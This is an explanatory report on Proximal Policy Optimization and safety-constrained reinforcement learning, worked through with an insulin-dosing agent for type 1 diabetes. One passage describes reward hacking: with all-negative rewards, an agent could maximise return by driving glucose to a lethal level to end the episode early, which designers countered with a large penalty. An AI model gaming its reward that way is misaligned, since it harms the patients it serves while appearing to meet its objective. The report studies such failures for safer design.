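# Proximal Policy Optimization for safety-constrained agents: how it works, how it fails, and what that means for medical decisions

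## What is a safety-constrained agent, and how does it learn by trial and error?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts on its environment and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. A safety-constrained agent must collect reward while keeping some measured harm under a limit that its designer sets in advance. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, is a reinforcement learning algorithm. With a limit on harm added, it is a standard baseline for training safety-constrained agents.

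In much of medicine, a clinician picks a treatment, watches the response and picks again. Insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes is a convenient example because decisions are frequent, a sensor measures the result within minutes, and good patient simulators exist.

### An agent that doses insulin

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must dose it themselves. Many wear a continuous glucose monitor, which takes a reading every five minutes, and a pump that delivers the insulin. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained agents to set the pump's dose from the monitor's readings, without any input from the patient. Most of the example comes from their set-up.

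Every five minutes, 288 times a day, the agent receives a *state*, a description of the current situation. In Fox and colleagues' work, the state is the last four hours of data, consisting of 48 glucose readings and 48 insulin amounts. The agent then chooses an *action*, here a dose of insulin, which can be any amount from zero to a maximum that depends on the patient.

The simulator tracks 13 physiological variables, but the agent never sees the true state. Its sensor is noisy, and it isn't told about meals. Four hours of history partly make up for this, since a steep rise in glucose usually means that the patient has eaten. Some other agents get more information. The agent in *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also receives the patient's estimates of the carbohydrates in each meal. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement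 Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) uses 14 inputs, including the time of day and the amount of insulin still active in the body.

The *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Here it is a neural network. Fox and colleagues' network outputs the centre and width of a bell curve. During training, the agent draws each dose at random from a squashed version of that curve, which lets it find out what slightly larger and smaller doses do. For testing, Fox and colleagues switched off the randomness and used the dose at the centre.

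An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one simulated day. It can stop early. Fox and colleagues, for example, end an episode if glucose falls below 10 or rises above 1,000 mg/dL.

### Why a dose is hard to judge

Insulin from a pump is delivered under the skin and takes time to reach the blood, and its effect on glucose lags further behind. The reading five minutes after a dose therefore carries almost no information about whether the dose was right. An agent that doses again because glucose has not yet fallen will pile one dose on another, which is known as stacking, and the combined effect later drives glucose dangerously low. To address this, Kwon and colleagues block a second dose within 60 minutes of the last one in their simulator, and they score each action on the glucose it should produce over the following two hours.

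The two possible errors also cause harm at different speeds. Too much insulin causes low glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can come on quickly and end in coma or death. The American Diabetes Association defines level 1 hypoglycaemia as glucose from 54 to just under 70 mg/dL and level 2 as anything below 54 (*Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results*).

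Too little insulin causes high glucose, which does most of its damage over years. The *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices* reviews three large trials showing that lower long-term glucose reduces damage to small blood vessels. Protection of the large vessels takes much longer to appear. According to *Progress in research on the association between glucose metabolism disorders*, very strict control may even raise mortality in type 2 patients at high cardiovascular risk, and hypoglycaemia is a suspected reason. Low glucose usually does harm quickly and high glucose slowly, but there are exceptions. *Re-starting or initiating guideline-recommended hypoglycemic agents for patients admitted with hyperglycemic crisis* notes that very high glucose can accompany ketoacidosis, an emergency that can kill without prompt treatment.

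Clinicians summarise all this with *time in range*, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. According to the review *Time in range*, the international targets for most people with diabetes are more than 70% of the time in range, less than 4% below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% below 54 mg/dL. For frail patients, the target for time in range drops to 50% and the limit on time below 70 mg/dL drops to 1%.

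### Return, critic and advantage

The reward has to turn a glucose reading into a score. Fox and colleagues use the negative of a published risk function that treats 70 and 280 mg/dL as equally bad, so the agent loses as much reward for a small dip below the target range as for a large rise above it. They also tried time in range as the reward and found that the risk function led to less hypoglycaemia.

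The agent's aim is the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Fox and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.99. At five-minute steps, a reward one hour away keeps about 89% of its weight, one four hours away 62%, and one a full day away less than 6%. That is long enough to cover the delayed effect of a dose, but far too short for kidney or eye damage ten years later. The reward therefore has to penalize high glucose when it happens, as a stand-in for harm that the agent will never observe.

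Every reward in this design is negative, so the quickest way for an agent to maximise their sum is to end the episode by driving glucose to a lethal level. To prevent this, Fox and colleagues added a penalty of 100,000 for early termination.

A return alone is a poor guide to whether an action was good. After a large unannounced meal every available dose leads to a bad afternoon, and the best of them still earns a low score. The remedy is to compare the result with what one should have expected. A second network, the *critic*, predicts the expected return from a state, $V^\pi(s)$, if the agent goes on following its policy. Write $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for the expected return after taking action $a$ first and following the policy from then on. The *advantage* is the difference:

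$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose the critic predicts a return of −300 after the meal, and the agent tries two units and gets −260. The estimated advantage is +40, so training should make two units more likely in such states, even though −260 is much worse than the return from a quiet night. The true advantage in any state averages to zero over the policy's own choices.

Algorithms like PPO learn by trial and error in a loop. The agent runs its policy for a while and records states, actions and rewards. The algorithm then estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse it did than expected, and makes the actions that did better more likely. The loop repeats with the updated policy.

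### Where the data come from, and how far a policy moves

*On-policy* methods, such as PPO, learn only from data generated by the current policy or a very recent one. *Off-policy* methods can reuse data from older or different policies. Fox and colleagues used soft actor-critic, an off-policy method that stores past experience and samples from it. *Offline* reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of past records, such as years of pump logs, and never interacts with a patient or a simulator, so it cannot test a dose that is missing from the records.

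Two measures describe how a policy's action probabilities change during training. *Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$$

A policy that chooses between no insulin and one unit with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If it chooses one option 99% of the time, its entropy is 0.06, and the agent has nearly stopped exploring. Soft actor-critic adds entropy to the reward to delay this.

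*KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree everywhere. If the old policy $p$ splits evenly and the new policy $q$ splits 80 to 20, the divergence is 0.22. If $q$ splits 99 to 1, it is 1.61. Swapping the old and new policies changes that last figure to 0.64. A large divergence is a warning for an on-policy method because the data came from a policy that is no longer in use.

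### Adding a limit on harm

So far the agent has had one score to maximise. The usual way to add a safety requirement is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Constrained" means that the environment issues a *cost* $c_t$ at each step alongside the reward, and that the designer fixes a *cost limit* $d$. In words, the problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at or below the limit. In symbols:

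$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

In the insulin example, let $c_t = 1$ if the reading is below 70 mg/dL and 0 otherwise. The total cost of a day is then the number of low readings. The clinical target is for less than 4% of readings to be low, which means at most 11 of the day's 288, so $d = 11$ is a natural choice. For a frail patient, the 1% target gives $d = 2$.

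Many definitions discount the cost as well as the reward. The sum here is undiscounted, as in the experiments in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei. This works better here because, with a discount factor of 0.99, a low reading at the end of the day would count for a small fraction of one at the start, and $d$ would no longer be a number of readings. Instead of a simple count, Kwon and colleagues use a graded risk score that covers both high and low glucose and adds penalties for intervening too often.

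The limit applies to an average over days, so a policy meets $d = 11$ exactly if it causes 44 low readings (more than three and a half hours' worth) on one day in four and none on the other three. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast such limits with instantaneous ones, such as a maximum dose, which must hold at every step. Instantaneous limits are stricter and harder to learn, and designers often enforce them with a separate filter on the agent's actions.

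### Why not simply subtract the harm from the reward?

A designer could skip the constraint and deduct a fixed penalty for each low reading, but Ray and colleagues point out that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing useful. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied their work, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. It is easier to choose an acceptable collision rate and let the algorithm adjust the fine, which is called the *multiplier* in constrained PPO.

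Sometimes no fixed penalty works. Suppose there are only two dosing plans, a cautious one that gives 60% time in range and 5 low readings a day, and an aggressive one that gives 80% and 20. With a limit of 11 low readings a day, the best policy follows the aggressive plan on 40% of days, which averages exactly 11 low readings and 68% time in range. If we replace the limit with a penalty of $w$ percentage points per low reading, the plans score $60 - 5w$ and $80 - 20w$. The aggressive plan scores higher when $w$ is below 4/3, and the cautious plan scores higher when $w$ is above it. At exactly 4/3 they tie, so the 40% mixture scores no better than any other. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains the general result that an ordinary problem with one reward always has a best policy without randomness, whereas a CMDP may need a random one.

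The toy case overstates the practical problem, because few clinicians would choose a treatment plan by lottery and real doses can be adjusted in small steps. But *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) shows the same failure in a smooth problem with a continuum of options, where every penalty leads to a solution at one extreme or the other.

Ramirez and colleagues' argument about accountability may matter more for medicine. A hospital can check a constraint such as "on average, at most 11 readings a day below 70" against sensor logs, and raising the limit to 20 is a visible decision to weaken it. With a penalty of "1.3 points per low reading", patients and regulators have no way to judge the rate at which it trades harm against benefit, and lowering the penalty can pass for routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues think penalties may be more appropriate for soft preferences,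 which arguably include avoiding a modest excess of glucose after dinner.

Critics of constrained reinforcement learning object that someone still has to write the cost function and can get it wrong. Ray and colleagues accept that costs need specifying, but answer that designers can learn them from human judgements, as they do with rewards. They also conjecture that a rule about what not to do will carry over to new tasks more easily than a reward will. The objection has some force in the insulin example, because counting low readings gives a 69 and a 40 the same cost. Adding a second cost for readings below 54, with its own limit of 2, would help. The agent also gets no credit under the constraint for doing better than the limit. Ray and colleagues defend thresholds by arguing that safety requirements generally have a point beyond which further reduction brings no useful gain. Hypoglycaemia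 has no obvious point like that above zero, so a sensible reward would keep penalising lows even when the agent is within its limit.

This section defines the problem but doesn't solve it. The rest of the report explains how PPO uses estimated advantages to improve a policy, and how the limit $d$ enters the calculation. It then covers why policies trained this way still exceed their limits, why two runs of the same training can end so differently, and what happens when the reward only roughly tracks the patient's health. It also covers where such an agent can practise without hurting anyone, and whether it will be safe with a patient it has never met. Developers also train language models with PPO and related methods, so the report considers whether the same faults appear when those models make clinical decisions, and how far the evidence justifies trusting any of these methods in patient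 care.

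## How does PPO update an agent's policy?

PPO is a policy gradient method, so it improves the policy directly, in many small steps, using estimated advantages. Unlike simpler methods, it limits how much each batch of data can change the policy. This lets the agent take many update steps on the same data with much less risk of ruining the policy.

### The policy gradient

A policy network contains thousands of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, written together as $\theta$. The *gradient* of a quantity is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises it fastest. Training consists of estimating the gradient of the expected return, taking a step in that direction and repeating. The standard estimate is

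$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big]$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the recorded steps, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes the recorded action more likely, and $\hat A_t$, the action's estimated advantage, scales the update in that direction and sets its sign. The logarithm corrects for how often the policy picks each dose. If the policy picks a dose once in a hundred times, the logarithm makes each update for that dose a hundred times larger. Without this correction, common doses would become more likely just because they are picked more often.

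The formula would also be right on average with the plain return in place of the advantage. But every return in the insulin example is negative, so the update would push down the probability of every recorded dose. Good doses would become relatively more likely only because the update pushed bad ones down harder. Averaging out these pushes takes a great deal of data. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible.

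The plain method's weakness is its sensitivity to step size. Suppose that in some state the policy can give either no insulin or one unit, and a single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of one unit to $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The probability starts at 0.20. The agent gives one unit and the estimated advantage is +2, so the gradient is $2 \times (1 - 0.20) = 1.6$. A step size of 0.1 raises the probability to 0.23, a step size of 1 raises it to 0.55, and a step size of 5 raises it to 0.999.

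Suppose the +2 was luck, because the patient happened to eat just after the dose. After the largest step, the agent withholds insulin only about once in 750 visits to that state, so its next batch of data contains almost no evidence that withholding was better. The gradient has also shrunk, because it is proportional to one minus the new probability of giving the unit. A unit with an advantage of −2 now pushes the policy back about 600 times more weakly than the lucky unit pushed it forward. Unlike a network in supervised learning, which learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, the agent collects its next examples with the damaged policy.

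The right step size is hard to guess for real networks. OpenAI's tutorial page *Trust Region Policy Optimization* warns that seemingly small changes in parameters can change performance greatly, so one bad step can collapse the policy. Tiny steps are safer, but OpenAI described progress with them as "hopelessly slow" in its 2017 announcement of PPO.

The plain method also wastes data, since it uses each batch for only one step. Taking several steps on the same batch would waste less, but *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017), the paper that introduced PPO, reports that this often leads to "destructively large policy updates".

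### Trust regions

To reuse a batch, the algorithm has to estimate how good a changed policy would be from data that the old policy collected. It does this with the probability ratio, the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \,/\, \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Most papers write the ratio $\rho_t(\theta)$ as $r_t(\theta)$, which is easy to confuse with the reward $r_t$. The average of $\rho_t(\theta)\hat A_t$ over the batch is the *surrogate objective*. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to give a certain dose, that dose's advantage counts double. Before the first step, the two policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and the surrogate has the same gradient as the plain method.

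PPO's surrogate objective reweights actions but doesn't correct for changes in which states the agent visits. A policy that gives more insulin will bring a patient's glucose near 60 mg/dL on more afternoons, and the old policy's data contain few examples of this. The more the new policy differs from the old one, the less informative the old data are about the states it will reach.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, put a bound on the resulting error. Writing $J$ for the expected return, they proved that

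$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \text{gain predicted by the surrogate} - C \max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

where $C = 4\gamma A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ and $A_{\max}$ is the size of the largest advantage in any state. If each update maximises the right-hand side, the return can never fall from one policy to the next, provided that the advantages are exact.

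The guarantee is too cautious to use directly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ is 39,600 times the largest advantage. A KL divergence of just 0.001 in a single state subtracts about 40 times the largest advantage, so only tiny steps are permitted. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) therefore replaces the penalty with a limit. It maximises the surrogate subject to an average KL divergence of at most $\delta$, which Schulman and colleagues set to 0.01 in their robot experiments. In the two-option example, that limit allows the probability of one unit to rise from 0.20 to about 0.26.

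In theory, TRPO should limit the largest divergence in any state, but it limits the average because a separate limit for every state is impractical. The difference could matter for a medical agent. Suppose glucose is falling fast in 1% of the recorded states. In those states, the policy could move from choosing between two actions equally to choosing one of them 96% of the time. If it changed nothing elsewhere, the average divergence would still be below 0.01. Schulman and colleagues found that the two limits performed similarly, but they could test the stricter one only on a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart.

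Enforcing the KL limit requires second derivatives, which describe how the slope for each parameter changes as every other parameter moves. They form a matrix with a row and a column for each parameter. Schulman and colleagues trained a network on Atari games with 33,500 parameters, which is small by current standards, but its matrix would have 1.1 billion entries. TRPO avoids building the matrix by using an iterative method that only requires the matrix's product with a vector. Each product takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient, and an update requires about ten of them, so a naive version spends over 90% of its computation on these products. TRPO then shortens the step until the surrogate improves and the KL limit holds. When the researchers left out this check, occasional steps wrecked the policy.

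How much computation this takes depends on the implementation. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) calls TRPO "highly inefficient" and hard to apply to large problems, but Schulman and colleagues found that computing the products on a tenth of the data reduces their total computation to about that of one extra gradient. The engineering objections in the 2017 paper seem stronger. TRPO is complicated to program and doesn't work with networks that contain random noise or with a policy and critic that share parameters.

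### The clipped objective

PPO drops the limit on KL divergence and builds the caution into the objective, so that ordinary gradient steps are enough. The objective is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\;\; \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

- $\theta$ stands for the parameters being adjusted. The old parameters stay fixed while the algorithm works on a batch.
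- $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over the recorded steps, and $t$ is the number of the step.
- $\rho_t(\theta)$ is the probability ratio for the action recorded at step $t$.
- $\hat A_t$ is that action's estimated advantage, which also stays fixed.
- $\epsilon$ is the clip range, usually 0.1 or 0.2.
- $\text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)$ replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$ and any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$.
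- $\min$ takes the smaller of the two products, so the objective is never more optimistic than the plain surrogate.

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the old policy gave a recorded one-unit dose with probability 0.20. After a few gradient steps, the new policy gives that dose with probability 0.30, so the ratio is 1.5.

If the advantage is +2, the plain product is $1.5 \times 2 = 3.0$ and the clipped product is $1.2 \times 2 = 2.4$, so the minimum is 2.4. Raising the dose's probability further leaves the minimum at 2.4, so the gradient from this dose is zero. Without the clip, the objective would keep rising to 10 at a probability of 1.

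If the advantage is −2, the policy has made a worse-than-average action more likely. This can easily happen because one network covers all states, so an update that improves the dose after breakfast may also make that dose more likely before bed. The plain product is −3.0 and the clipped product is −2.4, so the minimum is −3.0. That value still depends on the ratio, so its gradient pushes the probability back down. If the objective used only the clipped product, the gradient here would be zero and would not correct the mistake.

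Suppose instead that the probability has fallen to 0.10, giving a ratio of 0.5, and the advantage is −2. The plain product is −1.0 and the clipped product is $0.8 \times (-2) = -1.6$. The minimum is −1.6, which stays constant if the probability falls further, so this sample no longer pushes the policy to make the dose less likely.

| Ratio | Advantage | Plain product | Clipped product | Objective | Gradient from this dose |
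|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| 1.5 | −2 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | lowers the probability |
| 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |
| 0.5 | +2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | raises the probability |

The range is relative to the old probability. A dose with a probability of 0.20 can rise to 0.24 before its gradient disappears, but a dose with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. If every batch raised the second dose's probability to the edge of the range, it would take 22 batches to go from 0.01 to over 0.50. One lucky result with an unusually large dose therefore has a limited effect, and the agent has many chances to collect evidence against that dose.

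Clipping removes the incentive to move a probability past the edge, but doesn't prevent it. Other doses in the batch still have gradients, and because all the doses share a network, those gradients can push a probability well past the edge. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, another tutorial page, notes that the new policy can still end up too far from the old one. OpenAI's tutorial code therefore stops updating the policy on a batch once the average KL divergence passes a threshold, typically 0.01 or 0.05.

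The 2017 paper also describes a version of PPO without clipping. This version subtracts a penalty from the surrogate: a weight $\beta$ times the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. After each update, the algorithm doubles $\beta$ if the measured divergence is more than 1.5 times a target, and halves $\beta$ if it is less than the target divided by 1.5. This version performed worse than clipping in Schulman and colleagues' experiments, and they included it as a baseline. Most people who say "PPO" mean the clipped version.

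### Estimating the advantage

Everything so far takes $\hat A_t$ as given. The agent never observes an advantage, so it has to work one out from the recorded rewards and the critic's predictions. The building block is the surprise at a single step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Before acting, the critic predicted a return of $V(s_t)$. One step later the agent has received $r_t$ and has a fresh prediction for the rest. If the reward and the new prediction together beat the old prediction, $\delta_t$ is positive. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues set out in their 2015 paper, adds up the surprises that follow an action and gives later ones less weight:

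$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The sum runs to the end of the recorded stretch, and the designer sets $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In this section, $\lambda$ is always the GAE setting. Papers on constrained PPO often use the same letter for an unrelated quantity, the safety multiplier, which is the adjustable weight on cost.

In a three-step example, the agent gives a dose after a meal. Each step lasts half an hour, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The rewards are −4, −5 and −3. The critic predicts −30, −28, −20 and −15 for the four states, including the one after the last reward.

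$$\delta_0 = -4 + 0.99 \times (-28) + 30 = -1.72$$
$$\delta_1 = -5 + 0.99 \times (-20) + 28 = 3.20$$
$$\delta_2 = -3 + 0.99 \times (-15) + 20 = 2.15$$

Since $\gamma\lambda = 0.9405$, the advantage of the first dose is

$$\hat A_0 = -1.72 + 0.9405 \times 3.20 + 0.9405^2 \times 2.15 \approx 3.19$$

The dose looked like a mistake for half an hour because glucose was still rising and the insulin had not started to work. The next two steps went better than the critic had predicted, so the advantage estimate is clearly positive. It would have been 3.56 with $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 0$ it would have been −1.72, and PPO would have made a good dose less likely.

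The choice of $\lambda$ trades bias against variance. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses one real reward and relies on the critic for the rest. It varies little, but if the critic is wrong, the estimate is wrong in the same direction every time. At $\lambda = 1$, the estimate uses all the recorded rewards, so errors in the critic have little effect. But every snack and sensor error over the following hours adds noise to the estimate for a single dose. More data averages out noise but doesn't remove bias, so Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful.

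Intermediate values of $\lambda$ usually did best in the experiments. The best values were between 0.92 and 0.99 on the pole-balancing task, with 21 runs, and between 0.96 and 0.99 on a simulated two-legged walker, with nine runs. On a third task, in which the two-legged robot had to stand up from the floor, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well. The 2017 paper used 0.95, which became a common default.

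That default may not suit insulin dosing. The walking robot acts every hundredth of a second, whereas the pump acts every five minutes and insulin takes hours to finish working. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a surprise two hours after a dose counts for 23% of its full size, and one four hours after for 5%. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.99 increases those figures to 62% and 38% but adds noise. A good critic reduces the problem. The state in Fox and colleagues' design includes the last four hours of insulin, so a critic could learn that a large recent dose means lower glucose later and include that delayed effect in its prediction straight after the dose. Early in training the critic hasn't learned this yet, and a lower $\lambda$ makes the agent depend on it more.

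### The training loop

An *epoch* is one pass through the collected data, and a *minibatch* is the small random portion that the algorithm uses for one gradient step. For the insulin agent the loop looks like this:

```
start with a random policy (parameters θ) and a random critic V

repeat until training ends:

    1. COLLECT
       θ_old ← θ
       for each of N simulated patients, in parallel:
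           run the policy for T steps
           record each state, dose, reward and the dose's probability

    2. ESTIMATE ADVANTAGES
       for each recorded stretch, from its last step back to its first:
           δ_t ← r_t + γ V(s_t+1) − V(s_t)
           Â_t ← δ_t + γλ Â_t+1        (Â is 0 beyond the stretch)
           target_t ← Â_t + V(s_t)
       (where an episode ends, use 0 for V(s_t+1) and Â_t+1)

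    3. LEARN
       for each of K epochs:
           shuffle the N × T steps and split them into minibatches
           for each minibatch:
               take one gradient step that increases the average of
                   clipped objective
                   − c1 × (V(s_t) − target_t)²
                   + c2 × entropy of the policy in s_t

    4. DISCARD the data
```

The quantity in step 3 has three parts. The clipped objective improves the policy, the squared error trains the critic, and the entropy bonus keeps the agent exploring, as it does in soft actor-critic. The critic's target is its old prediction plus the estimated advantage. In the worked example, the target for the first state is −30 + 3.19 = −26.81, so training slightly raises the critic's prediction for that kind of afternoon. For their Atari experiments, Schulman and colleagues set $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 0.01$. For the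 robots, they used separate networks for policy and critic, which makes $c_1$ irrelevant, and left out the entropy bonus.

The algorithm has to estimate the advantages before it trains the critic on the same data. In the extreme case, if the critic had already memorised the batch, every $\delta_t$ would be zero, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

PPO collects experience in stretches of fixed length, which needn't match whole episodes. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) describes training on one complete episode at a time as a common mistake that is slow and scales badly to long episodes. If an episode lasts a day and a stretch ends at noon, the critic's prediction at noon replaces the rewards from the rest of the day, and the next stretch starts from there.

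In the robot experiments, each batch had 2,048 steps. With ten epochs and minibatches of 64, PPO took 320 gradient steps per batch, where the plain method would have taken one. For an insulin pump, 2,048 steps is about a week of wear, and the full training run of one million steps would take nine and a half years with a single patient. PPO would discard each week's data after using them, because the surrogate is reliable only near the policy that collected the data. Researchers can usually generate millions of trajectories at negligible cost, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), which makes discarding data practical in their work but not when the agent learns on patients.

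The official code also normalises the advantages in each minibatch, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, so that the step size doesn't depend on the units of the reward. This is usually harmless, but it could interact badly with very large penalties. Fox and colleagues, using a different algorithm, penalised their agent 100,000 for letting glucose reach a lethal level. Suppose a PPO minibatch contains one advantage of −100,000 and 63 ordinary ones between −2 and +2. After normalisation, all 63 are about +0.13, whether the doses were good or bad. From that minibatch, the agent would learn to avoid the lethal level but would learn almost nothing about ordinary dosing.

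### The 2017 results and current use

Schulman and colleagues first compared ways of limiting the update on seven simulated robot tasks. They trained each variant three times per task, for one million steps each time, and rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

| Variant | Average score over 21 runs |
|---|---|
| Clip range 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clip range 0.1 | 0.76 |
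| Adjustable KL penalty, best setting | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty, best setting | 0.72 |
| Clip range 0.3 | 0.70 |
| No limit on the update | −0.39 |

The unlimited version scored worse than random on average because of a very negative score on one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah. The results are strong evidence for limiting updates in some way, but weaker evidence for clipping over a penalty, because the gap between their scores, 0.82 and 0.74, is based on three runs per task and the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied.

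*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* also compared clipped PPO with TRPO and several other algorithms on robot tasks, and PPO did better on almost all of them. The results on 49 Atari games were more mixed. On average reward over the whole of training, which favors fast learning, PPO won 30 games. ACER, a more complicated algorithm that reuses old data, won 18, and A2C, a simpler policy gradient method, won one. On average reward over the last 100 episodes, which favors strong final performance, ACER won 28 games, PPO won 19 and A2C won one, with one tie.

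Clipping may contribute less to PPO's performance than these results suggest. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later traced most of PPO's advantage over TRPO to code details that the PPO paper had treated as minor or left out (*Implementation Matters in Deep RL*). The 2017 experiments also had no cost limit, so they are evidence of how well PPO collects reward, not of how safely it does so.

PPO spread largely because it was simple and worked fairly well on many problems with the same settings. It was already OpenAI's default reinforcement learning algorithm when the company announced it in 2017. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) described it as one of the most popular on-policy algorithms. Widely used libraries such as Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL include it, and Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers it among the main families of deep reinforcement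 learning. Its ideas are also still used to train language models. For example, *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the TRPO bound to train models on tasks whose answers a program can check.

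## How is a safety limit added to PPO, and why is PPO chosen for this?

Plain PPO does not account for a cost limit. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, note that algorithms like it are "not intended to consider or satisfy constraints". To add a limit, a designer has to include the cost in the quantity PPO maximises. The simplest way is to subtract a fixed penalty for every unsafe event. The standard alternative, PPO-Lagrangian, adjusts the penalty during training.

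### Fixed penalties

With a fixed weight $w$, the agent trains on $r_t - w c_t$ and PPO needs no changes. The hard part is choosing $w$. Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots to move forward while keeping the average torque (turning force) of their motors below 25%. They compared PPO at several fixed weights with their method, Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), which learns the weight during training. Each cell below gives the torque, then the reward.

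| Robot | No penalty | Weight of 0.1 | Learned weight (RCPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

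With a weight of 0.1, Ant stays well under the limit and keeps 77% of its reward, but HalfCheetah doesn't learn to run, and Swimmer loses most of its reward and still exceeds the limit. No fixed weight that Tessler and colleagues tried, from 0.00001 to 100, brought Humanoid under the 25% limit.

The learned weight did better overall, but it left three robots slightly above the limit. It did badly on Walker2d, where PPO with no penalty already met the limit and earned almost six times as much reward.

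A small change in the penalty weight can take it from too light to too heavy. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost to leaving a safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned reward but incurred a massive cost, while with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

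A good weight may not even carry over to a second version of the same task. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* reimplements the HalfCheetah experiment. A weight of 0.1 stopped the robot in the original, but with a weight of 1 in the new code, it still earned a reward of about 1,500 and averaged 39% torque, far over the limit. The post suggests that PPO's clipping may have slowed the policy's response to the penalty, but this can't fully explain the difference because Tessler and colleagues also used PPO.

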